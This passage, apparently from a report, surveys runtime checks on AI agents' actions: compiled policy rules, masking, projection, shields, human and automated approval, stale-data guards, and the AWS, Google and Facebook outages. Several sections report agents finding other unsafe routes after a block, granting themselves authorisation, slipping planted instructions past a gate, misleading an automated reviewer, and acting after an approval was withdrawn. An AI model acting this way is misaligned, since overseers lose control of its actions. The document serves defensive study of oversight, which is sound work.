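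The compiler's structural tests show that a rule can function. A formal proof could show that the gate's code always follows the encoded rule. Neither can show that the encoded rule means the same as the written clause, because both start from the encoded rule. Schneider described the same problem with a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, and some of those may be buried deep in the system.

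In one travel simulation, the compiled rule was weaker than the written clause. The policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants, but the rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. When a user asked the agent to send an email, planted text included an instruction to create an event about a hotel booking, and the gate allowed the event. Another compilation of the same policy had produced a stricter rule that would have blocked it, so the error resulted from random variation in the language model's output.

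An airline rule had the opposite fault. The compiler turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allows. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake and supported all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals, so comparing the two sets could not reveal the error. The researchers found it when a language model with the full policy reviewed a sample of refusals.

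The compiler can also omit clauses, and a gate's log would not show that a rule was missing. The compiler produced candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 fell under two clauses that no compiled rule covered.

Translation is a weak point in other systems too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and identifies it as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. The review rates the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low. Choosing from a fixed list of conditions should also be easier than writing in a planning language. But frequent errors at this step are especially dangerous, because a system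 can then correctly verify an agent's plan against the wrong rule.

A written policy sometimes leaves open questions that no compiler can resolve. In *NOMOS*, a language model judged 159 changes against the clauses in the researchers' hand-written rules and disagreed with those rules on 77. The paper attributes 43 of the disagreements to interpretation, such as whether one confirmation covers several changes, and 30 to the model's factual errors.

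An operator can look for these errors by writing test cases from the clause, especially for exceptions and near misses, before reading the encoded rule. For the airline clause, a test with a cabin upgrade on a basic economy ticket would have exposed the mistake. For the retailer's approval rule, the cases might include one order for $12,000, one for exactly $10,000, and two for $6,000 on the same day. The original rule gives the intended result for the first two cases but not for the pair of $6,000 orders.

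## What happens after an action fails the check

If a gate blocks an agent's order for 500 cartons, the retailer gets no cartons. Depending on how the system responds to the failed check, the result may be a few seconds' delay, a smaller delivery or an abandoned task. The gate can substitute another action, hand control to a simpler program, hold the order for a person to review, or send the refusal back to the agent so that it can plan again. An operator can also avoid many refusals by offering the agent only permitted options.

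### Refusing and replanning

An agent can propose a different action after a refusal, so a useful refusal includes the reason. If the purchasing agent learns that its order is $8,000 over budget and 150 cartons over capacity, it can work out that 300 cartons would fit, which it couldn't do from the word "refused" alone.

The AI company Anthropic uses this response in its coding agent, Claude Code. In the agent's "auto mode", a classifier (a model that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and dangerous ones) replaces the user's approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each refusal comes with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person decides. If there is no screen on which to ask, the software fails closed by ending the process.

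Replanning makes false blocks much less disruptive, because the agent usually needs only one retry to recover. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would have a better than even chance of at least one false block. If every block ended the session, few long tasks would finish.

An agent whose action is blocked may try to reach its goal through another forbidden action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an interviewee who refused several requests, watched the agent carry on with a different approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a gate blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than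 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated that result.

### A delivery simulation with and without enforcement

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) measured the negative effects of refusals with everything else held constant. The simulated planner in the study arranges a military medical evacuation and has to deliver the casualty's record to a medical facility. It is a fixed program that gives priority to the fastest facility and has no information about who may receive the record.

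The researchers generated 400 episodes, which varied in whether the fastest facility was forbidden, whether the planner could reach any permitted facility, whether command had already authorised the release, and whether the record held protected health information. The gate ran each proposed call on a copy of the simulated world and executed it only if the result broke no rule. If the gate blocked a call because of its destination, the planner tried the next facility. If authorisation was missing, the planner requested it and tried again.

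| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Records delivered | 100% | 85.0% |
| Records delivered without a violation | 23.0% | 85.0% |

The gate refused at least one call in 308 episodes. The planner went on to make a permitted delivery in 248 of them (80.5 percent) and abandoned the other 60. In those 60, the planner could not reach any permitted facility, so only a violation would have delivered the record. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

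Kekatos and colleagues describe the 15-point drop in deliveries as a trade-off for the guarantee, but permitted deliveries rose from 92 to 340. The recovery rate reflects the scenario more than it reflects agents in general, because the researchers had programmed the right reaction to each kind of refusal. The planner therefore recovered whenever a permitted facility was available.

A language model may respond to refusals less predictably. The researchers also ran a small one, Llama 3.2 3B, for 12 episodes in each condition. With a planted malicious instruction, it reached a prohibited state in six episodes without the gate and in none with it. The gate refused more calls when there was no planted instruction, averaging 4.6 per episode compared with 2.4 when there was one. Twelve episodes per condition are too few to estimate these rates precisely.

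The researchers then looked for ways around their gate and found three tools that could put a record somewhere forbidden without passing the check. They discovered one of these when an agent in a live run happened on steps that avoided the check. An agent could also grant itself the missing authorisation and release the record. They fixed these faults and reran the experiments. Such gaps matter more when agents replan, because each refusal prompts a search for another route. The researchers also tested whether the reasons given in refusals helped an attacker plan around the gate, and found no effect in their limited sample.

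### Removing forbidden options before the choice

*Action masking* removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work well. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the masked choice as

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses action *a* in state *s*, and φ is 1 for an action the check has verified as safe and 0 for any other. The sum runs over the safe actions. Suppose the purchasing agent would order 500 cartons with probability 0.7, 300 with probability 0.2 and 200 with probability 0.1. Masking removes the 500 and divides the other two probabilities by 0.3, so the agent orders 300 cartons two times in three and 200 one time in three.

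The retailer could get a similar effect with an ordering tool that offers only 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 cartons. Withholding a tool altogether is a coarser mask. A gate can test one proposed action at a time, whereas a mask requires listing every permitted action in advance, which is easy for six order quantities but impossible for emails. Krasowski and colleagues add that if the check can verify only a few actions efficiently, a learning agent cannot explore enough to find the best one.

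A mask also removes evidence that a reviewer might need. If the agent picks 300 from a menu, the log doesn't show that its plan called for 500, so nobody learns that the shop may run short or that the forecast may be wrong.

### The nearest permitted order

*Projection* lets the agent propose anything and replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. Krasowski and colleagues define the replacement as

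ã = arg min dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1,

which means the permitted action â at the smallest distance from the proposed action *a*.

For the order of 500 cartons, the $12,000 budget covers 300 and the warehouse has room for 350. Since 300 is a multiple of 50, the projected order is 300 cartons. It costs $12,000, so it still needs a manager's approval. If the gate has to produce an order that can go out without approval, it reduces the order to 250 cartons, which cost $10,000.

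Both orders may be too small. If the shop needs 420 cartons, an order for 300 leaves it 120 short and an order for 250 leaves it 170 short. Projection minimises the distance from what the agent proposed, not from what the shop needs. Because the supplier sells in lots of 50, covering the need would take 450 cartons, which is $6,000 over budget and 100 cartons more than the warehouse can hold. The agent could look for a second supplier or a later delivery, but only if the gate reports the change. Otherwise, the agent may still plan on having 500 cartons and promise them to customers.

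Projection, which replaces a failed action with the nearest permitted one, suits quantities that vary smoothly, such as force and speed. For example, the gate that Qin and colleagues designed for robots can allow a grasp but reduce its force and speed when people share the workspace. Some actions have no sensible nearest alternative. If a supplier is missing from the approved list, no particular supplier on the list is closest to it.

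Projection can also hide the size of a mistake from an agent that learns from results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Orders for 500 and 5,000 cartons would both become 300 and lead to the same sales, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the smaller error. Penalising the agent for each intervention can help. When Krasowski and colleagues trained agents to stabilise a simulated drone, adding such a penalty improved performance and reduced the number of interventions.

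In those experiments, masking, projection and replacement with a random safe action each prevented every violation. Random replacement earned the highest rewards on average, but this result comes from training, where random choices help an agent explore. It doesn't justify using random replacement in a deployed system, such as one that orders cartons for a retailer.

### Permitted now, stuck later

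Suppose the retailer has also signed a contract to buy at least one lot of 50 cartons from this supplier in each of the next three weeks. With a manager's approval, an order for 300 cartons today passes every check and uses up the budget. Next week the agent has no permitted option, because placing an order would exceed the budget and not placing one would break the contract.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, guards against this with *recursive feasibility*. The gate permits an action only if at least one permitted action will remain afterwards, and that later action has to meet the same condition. Krasowski and colleagues show by induction that a system starting in such a state always has a safe next step. For the retailer, the condition is

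cost of this order ≤ R − $2,000 × w,

where *R* is the remaining budget and *w* is the number of contract weeks still to come. Today the limit is $12,000 − $6,000 = $6,000, or 150 cartons. Next week at least $6,000 remains and two further weeks are still to come, so the agent can spend at least $2,000, which buys the lot it needs. The same calculation works for the last two weeks. The warehouse also has room for all 300 cartons if none of them sell.

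The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the forecast. If the price might rise to $50 a carton, the gate has to reserve $7,500 for the three contract orders. That leaves $4,500, enough for 100 cartons today. Allowing for more possible outcomes makes the gate more reliable but more restrictive, and here it worsens the shortage.

A *predictive safety filter* does the planning automatically. Before each action, it searches for a short sequence of permitted steps that begins as close as possible to the agent's proposal and ends in a state the system can maintain indefinitely. It executes only the first step, then searches again. If a search fails, the filter continues with the rest of its previous plan. After buying 150 cartons today, the retailer would have a stored plan to buy 50 in each of the next three weeks.

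A *shield* is a component that uses a model of actions' consequences to block or overrule unsafe ones. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), a classical shield blocks any action that could eventually lead to a bad state, however small the probability. Almost any purchase could end badly, so a shield this strict would stop most of the retailer's business.

Allowing a small risk makes the design harder, because whether an action is acceptable can then depend on earlier actions. There may also be no single most permissive shield. Two plans can each stay within the risk limit while a mixture of their steps exceeds it, so the shield has to block a step that one of the safe plans needs. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a practical method that forbids one action at a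 time until the risk is low enough, starting with those whose removal reduces risk the most for the least loss of useful work.

That method always leaves the agent free to halt, which helps only where halting is safe. A drone in the air can't just stop, and the retailer can't stop ordering during its contract. The shield in *MENTOR* (2026) therefore keeps a list of open duties and prevents the agent from ending a task until it has met them. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses how to ensure that an action leaves a feasible way to continue, for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements.

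### Backup controllers and data-centre cooling

The gate can also hand control to a simpler program. The Simplex architecture, an early version of this idea, pairs a high-performance controller with a more thoroughly verified one that can override it. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a backup controller may be the only workable response when there is no time to compute which actions are safe.

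The retailer's backup might buy one lot whenever stock falls below 100 cartons and the budget allows. It would respond poorly to a sudden rise in demand, but a manager could understand everything it might do. The backup has to take over early enough, because it cannot order anything if the agent has already spent the whole budget.

Google's data centre cooling is an early industrial example of automatic control with checks at more than one point. In 2016 Google and the AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for people to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced the next version, which controlled the cooling directly while operators supervised it. The technology news site ITWeb reported that every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different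 combinations of actions would affect energy use. It chose the actions that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints, and the data centre's controls verified them again.

Research on such methods has since spread widely. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies of reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees, in areas such as driving, drones and power systems, though few involved physical experiments. More recent work applies similar checks to language models. *SiLR* (2026) describes a gate for agents that manage power grids. It simulates each proposed tool call one step ahead and compares the violations on each branch of the grid, without a backup controller or a longer forecast. Every check therefore takes the same amount of computation, but a one-step test cannot show that the agent will still have a permitted action later.

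### Recovery when a permitted action fails

Some actions pass the check and then go wrong. A robot may drop a box, or a supplier may accept an order and ship half of it. Qin and colleagues tested this in their robot simulation by introducing failed grasps, blocked paths, perception errors and timeouts. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of setup and task.

| Set-up | Failures recovered | Recoveries that followed policy |
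|---|---|---|
| No checks | 33.4% | 0% |
| Filter on every proposal | 32.0% | 0% |
| Filter with a stricter second pass | 38.3% | 0% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 46.0% | 0% |
| Checks inside each robot skill | 58.0% | 53.8% |
| Full system with a recovery manager | 90.7% | 100% |

Qin and colleagues conclude that filtering before execution "contributes nothing to post-failure recovery". The results for the two filters on proposals fit that conclusion, but with the fixed rules, which also ran only before execution, the recovery rate was almost 13 points higher than with no checks.

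Removing parts of the system one at a time gives clearer evidence. The full system recovered from 93.0 percent of failures. Removing the recovery manager lowered that rate to 31.1 percent, while removing either one of the two pre-execution checks left it above 91 percent.

These percentages partly reflect success rates that the researchers programmed, so they don't predict how often a real robot would recover. But a gate that finishes before the robot moves can't respond if the robot then drops a box. The recovery manager can retry a limited number of times, run a repair routine, return to an earlier safe state, switch to a lower-risk mode, or stop and call for a person. But its attempts to return to an earlier state succeeded only 53.3 percent of the time, partly because some actions, such as inspecting an area, have no state to restore.

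### Escalating to a person

Unlike any of the automatic responses, a manager who receives the order for 500 cartons can ask the shop whether it needs 420, move money from another budget, rent extra space, or recognise that the forecast is wrong. She can also make an exception that the rule's author would have wanted.

A human reviewer's time is limited, so operators set levels for how much the agent may do without one. IMDA's four arrangements are one such scale, and Qin and colleagues also include modes in which a person can interrupt at any time or take direct control. Kekatos and colleagues instead grade by how certain a violation is. By default, their gate blocks definite violations and escalates suspected ones, such as a text that contains suspicious words.

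Claude Code grades actions by the harm they could do. Reading files needs no approval, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later in the version control history. The classifier checks almost everything else. Anthropic thus relies on after-the-fact review where mistakes are easy to find and reverse.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. The second option saves time, but the user no longer checks the details of each action. If the retailer's manager approved "orders to this supplier" for a session, the approval would cover an order for 500 cartons as well as one for 50.

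### How often people approve by routine

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives.

In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each coding session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

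Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so people guarding their own systems might be more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often safe ones are wrongly blocked. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

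Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan gives them more to judge than a single command does. Some of the rejected plans must have been turned down for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections show that users don't accept everything.

Frequent requests also lead people to switch the check off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request contained too little information (some cases fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the script contains.

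One way to interrupt users less often is to have an automated reviewer decide whether to approve an agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 within its sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but the automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

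Three requests are few enough for a person to read properly, but the arrangement depends on the reviewer's judgement. In synthetic tests, the reviewer missed about 10 percent of the cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it, and it does not check anything that happens inside the sandbox.

Better approval requests can help too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents an approval screen that links a proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined effect. For the retailer's second order of 150 cartons, such a screen would show the manager the $12,000 total as well as the $6,000 she is being asked to approve.

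## Stale data, outages and slow checks

A gate can fail when it reads data, applies a rule or returns an answer. The rule may be wrong or incomplete, as some of the compiled airline and retail rules were. Even a correct rule can give wrong answers when its data is out of date, and the gate gives no answer if its program has crashed or takes too long.

### The gap between check and effect

Suppose the retailer runs two purchasing agents under the corrected approval rule, which holds any order that would take the week's unapproved total above $10,000. Nobody has ordered anything this week, and each agent tries to order 150 cartons for $6,000.

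1. The first agent proposes its order. The gate reads a total of $0, adds $6,000 and lets the order through.
2. Before the gate has recorded that order, the second agent proposes its own. The gate reads $0 again and lets this order through too.
3. Both orders reach the supplier, and the gate records a total of $12,000 that no manager has approved.

The fault lay in *stale state*, which is data that was true when read but has changed by the time the action takes effect. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The rule was right, and the gate applied it correctly both times.

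A database can prevent this by reading the total, comparing it with the limit and writing the new total as one indivisible, or atomic, operation. The gate then has to check the two orders one at a time. When it checks the second, it finds a total of $6,000 and holds the order for a manager.

AI agents widen the gap between reading data and acting on it, because they may reason for several minutes and then wait hours for someone's approval. The data can change in that time, but many changes don't matter. In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that proposes an £80 refund when the limit is £100. If someone corrects the customer's name or lowers the limit to £90, the refund is still acceptable. If the limit falls to £50, or another worker has already paid the refund, the agent should not go ahead. They call any change in the data a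 version conflict, and a change that removes the justification for the action a decision conflict.

The ATR system stores the conditions that justify a pending action and rechecks only those that a change affects. In 210,000 controlled runs, it never wrongly allowed or blocked an action. However, the runs covered only 15 kinds of change, and developers had specified the right outcome for each. The result shows that ATR applies its conditions correctly, but not whether a business would think of all the conditions it needs.

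### Three guards against stale data

Zheng, Long and colleagues (a different group from the ActPlane researchers) measured how much it helps to tell the two kinds of conflict apart in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). Their test system, ShiftGuard, covers sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. While an action is pending, ShiftGuard makes a change that either rules the action out or leaves it safe.

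In one operation, an agent promotes a snapshot, which means it puts a saved copy of some data into use. The agent has read a record showing that the snapshot passed validation. The record is at version 17, and this number goes up whenever someone changes the record. The researchers compared three guards. The first blocks the action if anything in the system has changed, the second if the record's version has changed, and the third only if the safety condition no longer holds.

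| Change before the promotion | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit counter goes up, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program writes a note elsewhere, version stays 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Each guard makes its comparison in the same database operation as the write. The researchers also tested a check that ran as a separate step just before the write, and forced the change to happen between the check and the write. They ran 3,520 scripted trials of each arrangement.

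| | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The separate check did no better than no check. The change made the action unsafe in 45.5 percent of the trials, and all of those actions executed.

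Some of the other figures also depend on the test's design. The version guard blocked 80 percent of harmless changes because 80 percent of them altered the record itself. Safe completions include trials in which the guard blocked the agent but the record still ended up in a valid state, for instance because another program had already done the work. Those trials account for about 20 percentage points of each guard's score. The agent's own action went through safely in 9, 18 and 55 percent of trials, and no guard could have exceeded 55 percent.

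In a second set of trials, other programs changed the records at random moments. With sixteen of these programs running, agents that paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing made unsafe writes in up to 66 percent of attempts without a check. A separate check immediately before the write reduced unsafe writes to 0.2 percent or less across all the settings tried. So a late check protects well against accidental collisions even if it isn't part of the write, but it protects much less against someone who can choose when to make the change.

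The share of attempts that the version guard wrongly blocked rose from 4.8 percent when 10 percent of the other programs' changes were harmless to 45.5 percent when 70 percent were. A version check may therefore suit a contract that someone edits twice a year better than a stock record that changes every few seconds.

### Version numbers from the model

A version guard requires the version number of the data the agent read. In one design the model includes the number in its proposal, and in another the surrounding software records it when it gives the agent the data. On proposals from three small open-weight models, the first design let through unsafe writes in 4.9 percent of decisions and the second in none.

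Unsafe writes got through when models copied the version number incorrectly. Suppose the snapshot's record is at version 17 but the model writes 18. Validation then fails, and the record moves to version 18. The guard compares 18 with 18, finds no change and promotes a snapshot that has failed validation. Phi-4-mini wrote a wrong version in 43.7 percent of its proposals, and 14.7 percent of its decisions led to unsafe writes. For the models that copied the number correctly, that rate was 1.1 percent or lower. The more reliable models would rarely cause this problem, but the software already has the correct number, so the model doesn't need to supply it.

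### Conditions that nobody declared

The condition guard did best because its conditions covered everything the test could change. Zheng, Long and colleagues then tried five hazards outside those conditions, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, or a second program that had begun replacing the same password. The guard missed all five in every trial.

The cruder guards stopped three of the five hazards, because those three changed the record's version. That is a reason to keep a version check where a mistake would do serious harm, since it can catch problems that nobody listed. No guard stopped the other two, in which the relevant change was in a different table. In one of them, an agent deleted a file that another job had just started to use.

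The researchers tried to fix the file problem with a search for jobs that used the file. This worked if the job had already registered its use, but if it was registering at the same moment, all 100 test deletions still went through. The errors stopped only when both programs had to lock the file's record before doing anything, which added about 0.2 milliseconds. The retailer has the same problem with warehouse space. Checking for free space as part of the order helps little if the returns department can fill that space without taking the same lock.

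Giving the reason for a refusal also reduces retries that an incomplete condition might wrongly allow. In trials where the action had become unsafe, agents retried it after 48.2 percent of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and could see only an out-of-date copy of the data. When they had current data and were told which condition had failed, they retried after 1.6 percent of blocks.

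### Approvals that no longer apply

A person's approval can go stale, just as a stock figure can. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security faults, all since fixed, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that the user had approved even if someone had since rewritten it. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out.

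Santos-Grueiro tested whether capable agents notice that an approval has lapsed. The task instructions allowed a change only while its approval stood and the facts behind it were unchanged. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those facts. Each model was tested in 36 such runs for each way it could find out.

| Unauthorised changes in 36 runs | No signal | Status tool available | Notice sent |
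|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 22 | 0 |

The agents could not detect some of the silent changes. Rereading the data would have revealed 14 of them, but the two models still went ahead in 8 and 9 of those cases. Both obeyed a notice almost every time. The status tool helped much less with Sonnet 5.5, which used it after the change in only 12 runs, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6.

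The system that makes the change therefore needs to check the approval itself. In another test, three models fixed software bugs and tried to publish the results after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. A publishing service that checked only the code accepted all 12 publications. A service that also checked the approval as part of publishing accepted none. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent published to a test site instead, as its instructions allowed.

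This is harder when one system holds the approvals and another holds the records, because no single database operation covers both. Checking one and then the other leaves a gap again. Santos-Grueiro has the approval system issue a reservation, which is valid for one exact action, works once and soon expires. The records system uses up the reservation in the same operation that makes the change. If the retailer's manager approved 300 cartons, the ordering system might receive a ten-minute reservation for that order. But if the manager changed her mind after two minutes, the order could still go out. A shorter reservation reduces that risk, but more orders would fail because their reservations had expired.

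### AWS, October 2025

The best-documented failures of checks come from large computer networks. These networks used conventional automation, but its checks did the same job as an agent's gate.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened when a check went stale at Amazon's cloud-computing business in October 2025. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service that programs find through DNS, the internet's address book. One AWS program, the Planner, writes plans for which addresses DNS should list, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry them out.

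1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked, once, that it was newer than the plan already in use. It then ran into unusual delays while applying the plan.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its original check, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
4. The second Enactor then ran a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans. It deleted the one that was now in use, and DynamoDB's main address stopped leading anywhere.

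The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. The failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers traced it to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am, and customers could connect again by 2:40 am. Other services were affected for longer, and AWS dates the end of the whole event to 2:20 pm, more than fourteen hours after it began. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the fault and add further protection against wrong plans.

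Each update was atomic, so two Enactors could not mix their plans at one address. But the Enactor compared the plans' ages separately from the update. If it had compared them again as part of each write, the old plan could not have replaced the new one.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's failure happened because its check crashed, not because of timing between two programs. Every request had to pass through the check, so the requests failed too.

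Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. A program called Service Control checks that each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check. It released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, so the gradual release never tested it. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields was added, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The blank fields made Service Control crash and restart repeatedly around the world.

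Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had a switch for turning off the new check, and finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large Iowa region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they read from, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's preliminary notice, as quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, said the whole incident lasted three hours. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) lists 7 hours and 27 minutes, measured until Google marked the incident as resolved.

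Google had tested its code in stages but sent the policy everywhere at once. An operator of AI agents could easily do the same, because adding a supplier list or a spending limit to a gate feels like editing data. But such a change can stop every agent in the company, just as a bad software release can.

A safety check for AI models has since caused a smaller outage. Google Cloud (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change disrupted the filtering service that supports all its Gemini models. Customers' requests to the models returned overload errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, until engineers reversed the change and added capacity.

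### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's check was running on 4 October 2021 but still let a harmful command through. Facebook (2021) explained that its data centres communicate over a private network called the backbone. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity cut all of its connections. Facebook's "audit tool" was an execution-time check despite its name, because it examined such commands before they ran. A bug prevented it from stopping this one. The company has never described the bug, and told Communications of the ACM that it had nothing to add to its published account.

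A second check then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers were designed to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centres, since that usually meant their own connection was faulty. When only one site has a fault, this sends users to a healthy one. With the backbone down, every site failed the check and withdrew, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they still worked.

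Engineers could not connect to the data centres remotely, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their repair tools. Facebook had to send people to the sites, where physical security measures slowed them down. They then restored services in stages, because a sudden surge in traffic and electricity demand could have caused new failures. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* (Martinho and Strickx) reports, from outside Facebook's network, that facebook.com disappeared at about 15:50 UTC and returned at 21:20. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) gives Meta's own figure of about six hours for the outage.

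### Fail-open or fail-closed

An operator has to decide in advance what happens when a check can't run. In a *fail-open* design the actions proceed, and in a *fail-closed* design they stop. The choice depends on which does more harm, letting through the forbidden actions or holding up the acceptable ones. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions that are forbidden, *L* the average loss from a forbidden action and *c* the average cost of holding up an acceptable one. Failing open costs less on average if

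p × L < (1 − p) × c.

Suppose one in 100 of the retailer's orders is forbidden and each forbidden order loses $8,000 on average, while holding up an acceptable order costs $30. Failing open then costs an expected $80 per order and failing closed about $30, so the orders should wait. For cleaning supplies, where a forbidden order might lose only $50, failing open costs an expected 50 cents per order and is the better choice. The retailer can use a different setting for each kind of purchase.

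These figures can change during an outage. The cost of a held order rises as the shelves empty, and above about $81 per order, failing open would be cheaper for the retailer. The share of forbidden orders may also rise, particularly if someone crashed the gate to get an order past it. The formula uses averages, so it does not include tail cost, which may justify failing closed for the largest orders.

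After its outage, Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that it could still serve requests if one check broke. This makes sense for quotas, because some customers might use more than their share for an hour, but that is a small harm compared with refusing everybody. Service Control also checks authorisation, though, and failing open there could expose one customer's data to another. Google did not say whether it would treat quota and authorisation checks differently.

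Neither setting helps if the system can't tell that the check has failed. The page where AWS customers ask for help relied on another system for account information, and AWS had designed the page to skip that system if it didn't respond. During the October 2025 outage, the system responded with invalid information instead, and the page locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Facebook's audit tool had the opposite fault, because it appeared to be working but let through a command it should have stopped.

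A check can also block the action that would end an emergency. On 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut the electricity to a Google data centre in the UK. According to Google Cloud, engineers had disconnected a second supply line for repairs, but the far side of the open switch was still live. The controller for the backup generators measured voltage there, treated the building as having power, and did not start the generators. When staff tried to switch the building to another source remotely, the controller blocked that for the same reason. The batteries ran out before staff could finish switching it another way, and the main disruption to customers lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes.

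When a check is unavailable or faulty, a system can still block some actions and allow others. One way is to stop new actions but let those already under way continue. When AWS's management software lost contact with its servers, it could not start new customer machines on them, but the machines already running carried on. Another way is to limit how much a check may block. Faulty health tests at AWS removed working equipment from service, and engineers had to turn off the automatic removal. The company is adding a cap on how much capacity one load balancer, a device that spreads traffic among servers, can remove when health tests fail.

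A gate could also fall back on a saved copy of its rules and approvals, but the copy may be out of date. In ShiftGuard, a guard that read its policy from an out-of-date copy missed every policy change made while an action was pending. The retailer might accept that risk for orders below $2,000 and hold the others. It could also log every order sent during the outage and run the full check on each afterwards, while there was still time to cancel.

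Whatever the setting, someone must be able to turn the check off without relying on the check itself. Google had such a switch, and it is the main reason most regions recovered quickly. But Google's public status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed, and the first notice to customers took about an hour to appear.

### The cost of delay

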